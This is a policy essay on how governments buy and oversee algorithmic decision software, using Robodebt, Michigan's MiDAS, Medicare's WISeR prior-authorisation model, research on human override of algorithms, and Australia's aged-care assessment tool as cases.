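Australian officials designed Robodebt's central rule themselves, but an agency that buys a system may not notice that it is adopting a rule. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that buying software which embeds policy choices is a form of policymaking, though agencies treat it as ordinary contracting. It discusses a sentencing tool that took account of gender. Whether a court should do that is an important policy question, but according to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, Mulligan and Bamberger found no clear sign that the state government had considered it, and the evidence suggested that the vendor had made the choice.

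American agencies normally have to give reasons for their policies, and courts can overturn arbitrary ones. An agency that sets policy by buying software can avoid both checks. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make the policy choices in software visible to the public and politicians. *Procurement As Policy* also recommends "contestable design", in which a system shows users the settings that depend on value judgements and lets them revise those settings as they work.

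An agency cannot hold a public consultation on every setting in every program it buys, and most settings don't need one. The argument for consultation is strongest for settings that change who gets a benefit or penalty. A council can let its staff choose the defaults in payroll software, but it should not let a supplier decide whether a blank answer means that Mrs Dale can wash herself.

A software default can become policy, as it did in Arkansas. Federal rules required states to verify electronically that paid carers had made their visits. Arkansas adopted an app with optional location tracking, which recorded a breach when a carer left the property, even to run an errand or accompany the disabled person somewhere. The state could have removed the tracking and exempted people who managed their own care, but it did neither.

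Governments increasingly buy software before anyone has defined the decision it will affect. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, mainly in the United States and Europe. They described organisations buying off-the-shelf licences for tasks such as writing and document management instead of commissioning their own systems. Central IT departments increasingly negotiate these licences for the whole government and leave each agency to work out how to use them. Agencies also get AI through free trials, grants and new features in software they already have.

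Central buying can lower prices and make systems work together. A writing assistant bought this way carries little risk when it drafts a meeting agenda, but officials may also use it to summarise care files, and nobody will have tested it for that because it was bought for other uses. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* adds that some vendors exaggerate what their products can do, and that procurement officers have only a limited role when AI comes with a central licence or an existing product.

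Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who conducted the first empirical study of how American cities' purchasing practices shape decisions about AI, note that governments acquire most of their AI tools from outside vendors. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review proposals that bypass the usual invitation for bids, and who has enough leverage to manage the risks. A city that reviews only formal tenders will miss a free trial, even if officials use it to decide cases.

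### What state contracts contain

In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah to see what governments ask for. The last column of the table converts their percentages into approximate numbers.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number |
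|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, such as who pays for losses | 77% | 2,904 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 91 |

There was less than one fairness or accountability provision for every two contracts. The percentages are an imperfect measure, because one strong audit clause can protect an agency better than ten vague ones, and a contract for transcription software may not need a bias test. Three states also cannot represent all fifty. But Utah's contracts matter beyond its borders because the state negotiated many of the shared agreements that other governments can join without running their own bidding process.

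Kim and Kesari also used 621 state contracts from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group. States had signed more than four in five of these through one such shared scheme. Sharing a contract saves each buyer time and can increase their bargaining power, but any clause missing from the first contract is also missing from the later ones. The average contract lasted seven years. In that time, staff may learn the supplier's system and forget the underlying process, and the agency may have no right to the data it would need to switch suppliers. In Idaho, a state agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret.

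Michigan signed a contract worth about $47 million in 2013 for an unemployment benefits system called MiDAS. Between 2013 and 2015 the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Kim and Kesari report a false-positive rate of 93 per cent, which apparently means that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. The state later chose a replacement under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. Neither contract had meaningful provisions for explaining the algorithm, testing it for bias or having outsiders audit its performance.

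Kim and Kesari believe such provisions could have revealed the errors earlier. This is plausible because even a small random sample would expose a system that is wrong nine times out of ten. Since a right to audit helps only if someone uses it, their proposals include a rule of "no test, no renewal", shorter contracts and a fact sheet in which suppliers disclose their training data, test results and known limitations. To avoid delaying simple purchases, they recommend the approach of San José in California, where a privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and examines only high-risk ones in detail.

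### Paying a company for what the state does not spend

Payment terms can influence decisions more directly than defaults. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing a scheme called WISeR in six states. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 kinds of treatment, including certain spinal injections and nerve stimulators, must first seek approval from a private company that uses AI to review requests. The scheme is due to run until the end of 2031 and is one of the largest expansions of advance approval in Medicare's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

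CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the official case for the model. CMS, which runs Medicare, cites estimates that the programme spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on treatments of little value in 2022. Medicare usually pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing more, and unnecessary surgery can injure patients. Requiring advance approval helped cut half-yearly spending on one group of outpatient treatments from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. A similar scheme for routine ambulance journeys had no measurable ill effect on patients. These results support checking some treatments in advance, but not paying the reviewer a share of the savings, which CMS itself calls a novel approach.

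In simplified form, a company's payment is:

payment = lasting refusals × average cost of treatment × (1 − usual refusal rate) × company's share × quality adjustment

A refusal is "lasting" if Medicare never pays for the treatment. The usual refusal rate is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors used to reject as medically unnecessary, so the company earns nothing for savings that would probably have happened anyway.

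Suppose a company reviews 10,000 requests for a treatment that costs $5,000. It refuses 2,000, but doctors later get 500 of these approved, which leaves 1,500 lasting refusals. If the usual refusal rate is 3 per cent, the company's share is 10 per cent and its quality score is good, it earns $727,500 from the lasting refusals and nothing from the requests it approves.

CMS included several safeguards. The companies must apply Medicare's published coverage rules, and a human clinician must review every refusal. If a doctor resubmits a request several times within 120 days, the company can be paid for only one refusal, and it loses that payment if the doctor later succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, surveys doctors and patients, and tries to exclude treatments where a delay could endanger the patient.

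These safeguards are weaker when patients give up. The company keeps its payment unless the doctor gets a new request approved, or provides the treatment without assurance of payment and then wins an appeal. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal. The quality adjustment may not make up for this, because low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to CMS records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. In the example, a 10 per cent cut would cost the company $72,750, which it could recover by wrongly refusing 167 more requests if nobody successfully contested them. CMS can also demand corrective action or remove a company, so this calculation does not show that any company would gain overall, but it does show that deterring wrongful refusals depends heavily on those other sanctions.

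The early results are poor. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained by suing the government. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. About a month before the launch, another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready. That default protected patients at Medicare's expense, the opposite of Robodebt's default. Even so, by March doctors in Ohio, where Innovaccer handles requests, were complaining of several-week waits and patients in pain.

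EFF opposes much government use of automated decisions, but CMS's own letters confirm that the agency was worried. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that between January and March CMS challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals. The letters became public in October, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argued in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that they showed the need for stronger legal limits. The letters also show that CMS was monitoring the companies, though it found the problems after patients had begun to wait.

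None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. A company that refuses most requests might be denying good care or receiving many bad requests, and only an audit of a random sample could show which. Federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The savings may also be small. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, because most of the spending involved is on skin substitutes for wounds, and that spending is growing largely because of rising prices, which advance approval does not change.

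*CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR in May 2026, but the scheme was still running in November. A less risky contract would pay the same fee whether the company approves or refuses a request, so it would earn nothing extra by refusing. At $70 a request, the company in the example would earn $700,000 for its 10,000 reviews, close to what it earns now. It might rush the work, so CMS would still need to audit random samples of approvals and refusals and deduct money for mistakes of either kind.

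### Clauses that preserve judgement

If Mrs Dale's council buys software to help set care hours, its tender and contract can guard against many of these failures.

| Clause | What the council could require | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated public outcome | More awards that match independent assessors' answers, and shorter waits | Paying for refusals, as WISeR does |
| Option to buy nothing | Comparison of every bid with a simpler form or more staff, and a right to reject them all | Buying licences before defining a need |
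| Access to rules and logs | A copy of every rule, and a record of the data and software version behind each award, which the council may show the applicant | A secret formula, as in Idaho |
| Right to change thresholds | Council approval of every default before launch, and free changes within five working days | A supplier's setting becoming policy, as in Arkansas |
| Independent testing | Tests before launch and each renewal, by people the supplier does not choose | Years of undetected errors, as with MiDAS |
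| Exit | A right to leave at 90 days' notice, with all data in a usable format and help with the move | Dependence on one supplier for seven years or more |

A council has to first secure the option of buying nothing, because it cannot credibly reject every bid after promising the savings or dismissing its assessors.

What counts as access to the rules depends on the technique. The council can read a points table line by line. For a language-model agent, the council needs the instructions the supplier wrote, the documents the agent read and notice of any change of model, since a new model may give different answers to the same file. The council must also be free to run its own test cases.

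The contract's testing clauses should specify who receives the results. During Robodebt, the Australian government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix parts of the scheme, but never took delivery of the critical report the firm prepared. If the council's contract requires each test report to go directly to its elected members and auditor, a project manager cannot avoid critical findings by declining to accept the report.

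Suppliers charge less when they can count on a long contract, so a council pays more for the right to leave early. Suppose a supplier offers software for £200,000 a year on a fixed five-year term, or for £230,000 a year if the council can leave after two years. If the council stays for all five years, the flexible contract costs £150,000 more. If it leaves after two, the flexible contract costs £540,000 less, because the council doesn't have to keep paying for software it no longer uses. The flexible contract is cheaper on average if the chance of wanting to leave after two years is above about 22 per cent. Kim and Kesari cite failure rates of 70 to 85 per cent for government AI projects, and even if the true rate is much lower, the right to leave would probably be worth buying.

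A small council may not be able to get these terms alone. Shared purchasing can help if the first buyer negotiates them well, because the other buyers then get the same protection. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, now has more than 3,000 members from about 900 American public agencies, and vendors cannot join its procurement committee.

Contract clauses do not cover software that an agency writes itself, as Robodebt showed, or an assistant that staff already have under a central licence. The council needs internal rules for these, including a ban on using any tool to summarise or score care applications until someone has tested it for that use. The council must also decide whether the official who visits Mrs Dale can change the software's figure, which Australia no longer allows its aged-care assessors to do.

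## Deciding what the official may still do

The official who visits Mrs Dale thinks she needs seven hours of care a week, but the software's answer is four. The outcome depends on when he sees that answer and what power he has to change it. The council can choose among five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mrs Dale's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official decides first, then sees the output | He records seven, sees four, and confirms or revises his figure | Saves little staff time |
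| Official sees the output first | He starts from four and may settle on five | The first number can pull his judgement towards it |
| Official may override with reasons | Four goes out unless he writes a case for seven | Extra work discourages justified changes |
| Official may only refer the case upward | A senior official who has never met her chooses | Delay, and loss of what he learned on the visit |
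| Official has no part in the result | He records the facts and four goes out | Facts that the form omits cannot count |

Whether an official sees a system's suggestion before or after making his own judgement can change what he decides. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredients to swap in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some versions of the task pushed people to think before accepting a suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People using these versions followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. They also gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. Swapping ingredients is very different from awarding care, but the result gives managers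 reason to worry that officials may prefer tools that lead them to check less.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Many policies require human oversight without showing that it works. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume a person working with an algorithm will notice and correct its errors. The research he reviewed mostly contradicted this. People were poor at judging how accurate an algorithm was, and they followed bad advice and rejected good advice.

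He also argued that such policies can make matters worse by helping agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. Suppose critics object that a fraud score is unreliable. The agency replies that an official will check every result, and legislators let it go ahead. If the official cannot spot the errors, the score does as much harm as it would without the checks, but the agency now has an answer to its critics and a junior employee to blame.

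Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review both claims, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the official. These requirements could delay useful tools as well as bad ones, because few agencies have such evidence. But an agency could collect some cheaply by planting known errors in a few hundred old cases and counting how many its officials catch.

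His argument about legitimacy depends on his argument about ability. If officials do correct many errors, a promise that they will check is a real safeguard. The evidence on whether they do is too varied to support a general rule for or against human oversight.

### What officials do with advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 people made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. It also found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype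 about the teacher's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they did not follow stereotyped advice more than other advice. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants careful. Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result.

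These experiments do not rule out automation bias in real agencies. They compared trust in a machine with trust in a human expert, so participants could have trusted both too much. Participants also made only a few decisions about invented teachers, while an official may see the same software give sensible answers hundreds of times before it makes a mistake.

In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed a predictive policing system's recommendations when these agreed with their intuitive professional judgement. The officers used a realistic mock-up of such a system, and the researchers varied whether its recommendation agreed with the officers' judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Explanations made no difference to the officers' trust. Officers who use advice this way would resist a faulty system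 if their own instincts were sound, but they would also resist good advice that contradicted a prejudice. An agency that buys software to reduce officers' bias therefore cannot expect advice alone to do it.

Neither study could show whether overrides improve decisions about real people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured this for American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. They used the largely random assignment of cases to deal with missing outcomes. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

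The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. An average for all judges would not have shown that some were better. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges with good records, but it would need many decisions from each judge to distinguish skill from luck. It would also have to explain to a defendant why his judge has less power than another. Showing each judge his own results would be easier to defend.

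Child-protection staff have produced some of the most favourable results. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-abuse risk software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff who screen calls were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, so other evidence about the family must have guided them.

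*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of the county's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 per cent. Staff reduced it to 9 per cent. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, and the results for accuracy were more mixed.

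A randomised trial comes closer to measuring whether a risk score protects children. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Christopher Mills gave some American child-protection teams access to a score for a random selection of referrals. Children in those referrals later had fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the other referrals. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring referrals. The score seems to have helped partly by letting them concentrate on other information. Measuring only how often they followed the score would not have shown this.

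The contrast with the bail judges is probably due largely to the information each had. Allegheny's score is based on administrative records, while the person answering the phone also hears the allegation. Judges may know little about a defendant beyond the charge and criminal record, which the algorithm also uses. But the type of information cannot be the whole explanation, since some judges used extra facts well and others did not.

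*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Adding AI tended to improve results when the person was better at the task, while adding a person tended to worsen them when the AI was better. As models improve, a quick human check of every result will therefore help with fewer tasks, unless the person has information that the model lacks.

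### When review adds errors

Having officials review a system's decisions can increase the number of errors, even if they are more likely to change a wrong result than a right one. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 per cent wrong. Officials review them all, correcting 30 per cent of the 100 wrong results and spoiling 5 per cent of the 900 right ones. They correct 30 errors and create 45 new ones, so the total rises to 115, or 11.5 per cent. The total rises because there are nine times as many right results as wrong ones, while officials are only six times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one.

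For decisions with two possible answers, the general formula is:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Review reduces errors only if c ÷ s is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that officials correct, and s is the share of right results that they spoil. In the example, officials must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one. If they still spoil 5 per cent of right results, they must correct more than 45 per cent of wrong ones. If they still correct 30 per cent of wrong results, they must spoil fewer than 3.3 per cent of right ones.

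| System's error rate | c must exceed s by a factor of | Share of errors officials must correct if they spoil 5% of right results |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | More than 12% |
| 10% | 9 | More than 45% |
| 5% | 19 | More than 95% |
| 2% | 49 | Impossible |

If a system gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, officials who corrected every mistake but spoiled 5 per cent of the correct results would raise the error rate to 4.9 per cent. A more accurate system therefore needs more careful reviewers, although its accuracy gives them less reason to be careful.

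An agency can find out whether review helps without knowing all three rates. It can send a random sample of overrides to an independent panel and ask whether each one replaced a wrong result with a right one or the reverse. Review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, only 30 of the officials' 75 overrides, or 40 per cent, are correct.

Counting errors equally can mislead. If wrongly refusing care does twice as much harm as wrongly granting it, and officials only change refusals to awards, the 30 refusals they correct would have done as much harm as 60 wrong awards. Officials add only 45 wrong awards, so their review would do more good than harm even though it raises the error rate. The council should decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of error, and budget for the extra care that will be awarded if officials can override only refusals.

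Officials can do much better when they concentrate on cases where they know something the software does not. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 cases the visiting official learns a relevant fact that the form has no place for, such as a son's night shifts. The software gets half of these 100 wrong and makes its other 50 errors among the remaining 900. If officials review only the 100, correcting 30 of the 50 errors and spoiling 5 of the 50 right results, the total falls from 100 errors to 75. They spoil 10 per cent of the right results they review, up from 5 per cent before, but review still helps because half of the results they review are wrong.

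This also uses time better. Spending six minutes on each of 1,000 cases takes 100 hours, enough for an hour on each of the 100. An official with an hour can phone a hospital or a relative, but one with six minutes can do little more than reread the form the software has already processed. The gain depends on someone making the visit.

An agency could let officials override the software only when they record a fact the software did not have, which would give the agency something to check. This rule would be too narrow where the software has all the facts but weighs them badly. In those cases the agency needs to change the software, or officials will have to correct the same mistake every day.

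### Rationing overrides

Even where officials have a power to override, they may not be able to use it freely. A manager may question anyone who overrides more than colleagues do, or there may be too few places in a better service. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited budget and work out how an ideal official would spend it. He has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of cases. In each case he sees how much good an override would do and either uses one or saves it. The best rule is a threshold:

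override if the gain now ≥ value of the remaining cases with this override − their value without it

Suppose an official has one override left and two cases to decide, the first of which is Mrs Dale's. The software is right in half of cases, and in the rest an override adds an average of four hours of care a week. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth two hours on average, so he should use it on the first only if it adds at least two. Mrs Dale would gain three, so he uses it. Now suppose the software is wrong in only one case in ten, but by an average of 40 hours, because it misses people who need care day and night. Saving the override is then worth four hours, which is more than Mrs Dale would gain, so he saves it and she gets only four hours of care.

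Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, how often the ideal official overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If every gain doubled, his threshold for overriding would double too, so he would override just as often. He waits for the best cases when a few offer enormous gains, but uses his overrides early when the gains are all similar.

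They compared this with records from homelessness services in St Louis, where staff place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Staff departed from the usual pattern more often when places had just become free, on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past decisions, so their "overrides" are departures from an estimated rule. They acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing.

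If officials do use their overrides early, the override budget would create noise, because a person who applies on a Friday may get a worse result than someone with the same needs who applied on Monday. The model also assumes that officials can see exactly how much good each override would do, which apparently few of the bail judges could. The model suits housing places, which are scarce, better than a legal entitlement. A council that refused Mrs Dale the hours she "reasonably needs" because her official had used up his overrides would be fettering its discretion. An agency can detect an unofficial ration by checking whether override rates fall towards the end of the week or after managers circulate league tables.

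### Australia removes the override

Australia dealt with inconsistent officials by taking away their power to decide funding and priority in its Support at Home programme, which subsidises help for older people who want to keep living at home. An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated instruments. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care publication. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

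Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding calculation. The algorithm starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than another with similar needs. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but do not specify the third layer's regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data. The department says that the tool follows rules and is not AI. An internal email says that it is not a "black box" and that independent experts could examine it.

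The tool grew out of a Royal Commission on aged care, which recommended in 2021 replacing the existing assessment processes with a single one. Development had already begun in 2020. A small trial in 2022 used actors in place of applicants, and a larger one from April 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments in three months. Assessors could override the results in the early trials. The tool came into general use in July 2024, and under guidance from May 2025 assessors could still accept or adjust its results, as HelloCare reports.

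By then the government had already decided to end this. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the government had made the decision before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. They called it a decision "made by government" through the normal budget process and did not name a minister. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, along with a new Aged Care Act.

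The department planned to send the revised manual to assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before. Staff could still override the result to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a move to residential care, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The software kept its override button and still asked for a reason, but the department would monitor the button's use and raise improper overrides with the organisations that employ assessors. A question in the department's briefing began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would use their judgement when completing the questionnaire.

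Legally, a person still makes the decision. An "assessment delegate" approves each classification, but the Rules require the delegate to approve the level the algorithm produces. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has completed the tool properly. The delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person.

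That check helps with data-entry mistakes, but not when the questions leave something out. Assessors can type notes in free-text fields and use them to write a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. An Australian assessor could note that Mrs Dale's son works night shifts, but this would not affect her funding unless a set question also captured it.

### What the trial data could support

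The department often defends the algorithm by pointing to the 22,002 assessments in the 2023 trial. It had hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to review them. In its report, which is among the released documents, Taylor Fry considered whether the data were fit for building a classification system, but it did not review the model that the department built from them.

The firm's opinion also mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding, and treated the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker as important. It called the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person "out of scope". It urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion and to validate the data further.

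The data also had gaps. The incontinence and depression scales each had results for fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people, probably because assessors use these scales only when someone shows signs of the problem. Assessors also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A model can still perform well with gaps like these, but the department would need to test it separately on people with dementia or depression.

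Although none of this shows that the algorithm is inaccurate, the review does not support the decision to remove the override, because the firm never examined whether to remove it. At the time, the department apparently intended to use further testing to decide how much responsibility a human decision-maker would keep.

### The government's case for consistency

The government had a serious reason to act. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the April hearing that the old system "wasn't working", because people with similar needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of the old home-care packages at the highest of four levels, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Recipients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which the department took as evidence that some had been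 given more than they needed.

Both figures fit the government's explanation but don't prove it. One region may have older or sicker applicants than another, so the department would have to compare people with similar needs. Unspent money can also mean that there were no carers to hire. But the gap between 25 and 60 per cent is large, and differences between assessors probably explain some of it. Funding is also limited, so an assessor who is generous to everyone she meets uses money that could have helped someone still waiting for a place.

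A ban on overrides removes the inconsistency that arises when assessors change the algorithm's result. Assessors still have to judge how to record what they see, and in the roughly 24 per cent of assessments that took place by telephone, they could not see the person at all. Two assessors may enter different answers for the same person, and the algorithm will then assign different funding. An assessor who can no longer correct a result also has a reason to adjust the answers until the level looks right, which would hide her judgement from the department. Nobody has published evidence on how often that happens.

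The department could have reduced inconsistency without completely banning adjustments. It could have let assessors move a person by one level if they recorded a fact that the questions missed, and had a second assessor check a sample. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, when they could still adjust results. An independent panel could have reviewed a few hundred of the cases they changed and reported how often the assessor was right and how often the algorithm was.

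### Complaints and the Senate's bill

Complaints began soon after the change. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The comparison with Robodebt is loose, because Robodebt had no legal basis, while Australia's aged-care law requires delegates to follow the algorithm. But in both schemes the official closest to the case could do little about a wrong result.

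Pocock described an older man with a severe visual impairment who could reach the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reports that the algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2. Pocock said any experienced clinician could see he needed level 4, since he could not tell which medicines he was taking. His daughter moved in and used up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment. This is a politician's account of one constituent, but the mechanism is believable. Every recorded answer could be true and the result still wrong, and a delegate who checks only the answers will miss the error.

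At the same hearing, officials confirmed that no outside body had audited the algorithm's results. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, replied that more than 200,000 assessments had informed the design, that the department employs clinicians, and that it had validated the tool in stages instead of testing only the final product. Testing in stages helps find faults early, but it cannot replace a test of the final version, because a small change to a threshold can move thousands of people to a different level. Comley said it was difficult to say how far the final algorithm matched the one tested.

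*Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an analysis for Open Forum, also says that no study has tested how well the tool's results predict the services people go on to need. Its other criticism, that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound, is weaker because some errors may cancel out when the tool combines them.

Requests for internal review give some idea of the dissatisfaction. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181. It changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 per cent. Aged Care Guide later reported 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside, with another 215 requests withdrawn and 102 found to have no legal standing. If these are the same kind of review, officials changed 59 per cent of decisions, leaving out the last two groups. Neither percentage measures the tool's error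 rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and many people with wrong results never ask.

The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee had been examining Support at Home almost since the program began. The committee's *Support at Home Program* page dates the referral to 4 November 2025, and Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* page lists the hearing on 1 April. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced a separate investigation later that month. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported that investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

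On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock sponsored it, and the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the algorithm consistently underassesses need. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believe understates a person's needs or priority. Because it addresses only underestimates, it could raise spending as well as correct mistakes.

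The same morning, Rae made a smaller concession, accepting that some people's complex circumstances do not fit neatly into a framework (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). Assessors who believed the tool had not captured someone's needs could escalate the case to the "system governor", who is the secretary of the department (The Weekly Source, 2026). The Weekly Source also reports that only the governing Labor Party had voted against the Senate's bill. By August the bill had stalled, after Labor moved to shut down debate on it (Aged Care Insite).

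Also in July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among several settings that were "all too often accelerating decline". The others included waiting times, higher prices and co-payments, so restoring the override would fix only part of the problem.

### The Ombudsman's report and the route for 2027

The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change results even when they judged them clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry.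 One covered explaining automated decisions and making their rules public, and the other covered a body to audit them.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. When the department again cited its trials and the 200,000 assessments, the Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

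The Ombudsman's finding is about how the department ran the system and what it could justify. It strongly supports the view that people need a way to correct bad results. But the Ombudsman did not measure how often the tool's results were wrong, or test whether they were clinically correct, and the error rate matters for choosing a remedy. If the tool is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, even fairly careless overrides would help, as long as assessors were more than four times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, unrestricted overrides could easily add more errors than they remove.

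The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to its own narrower plan. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

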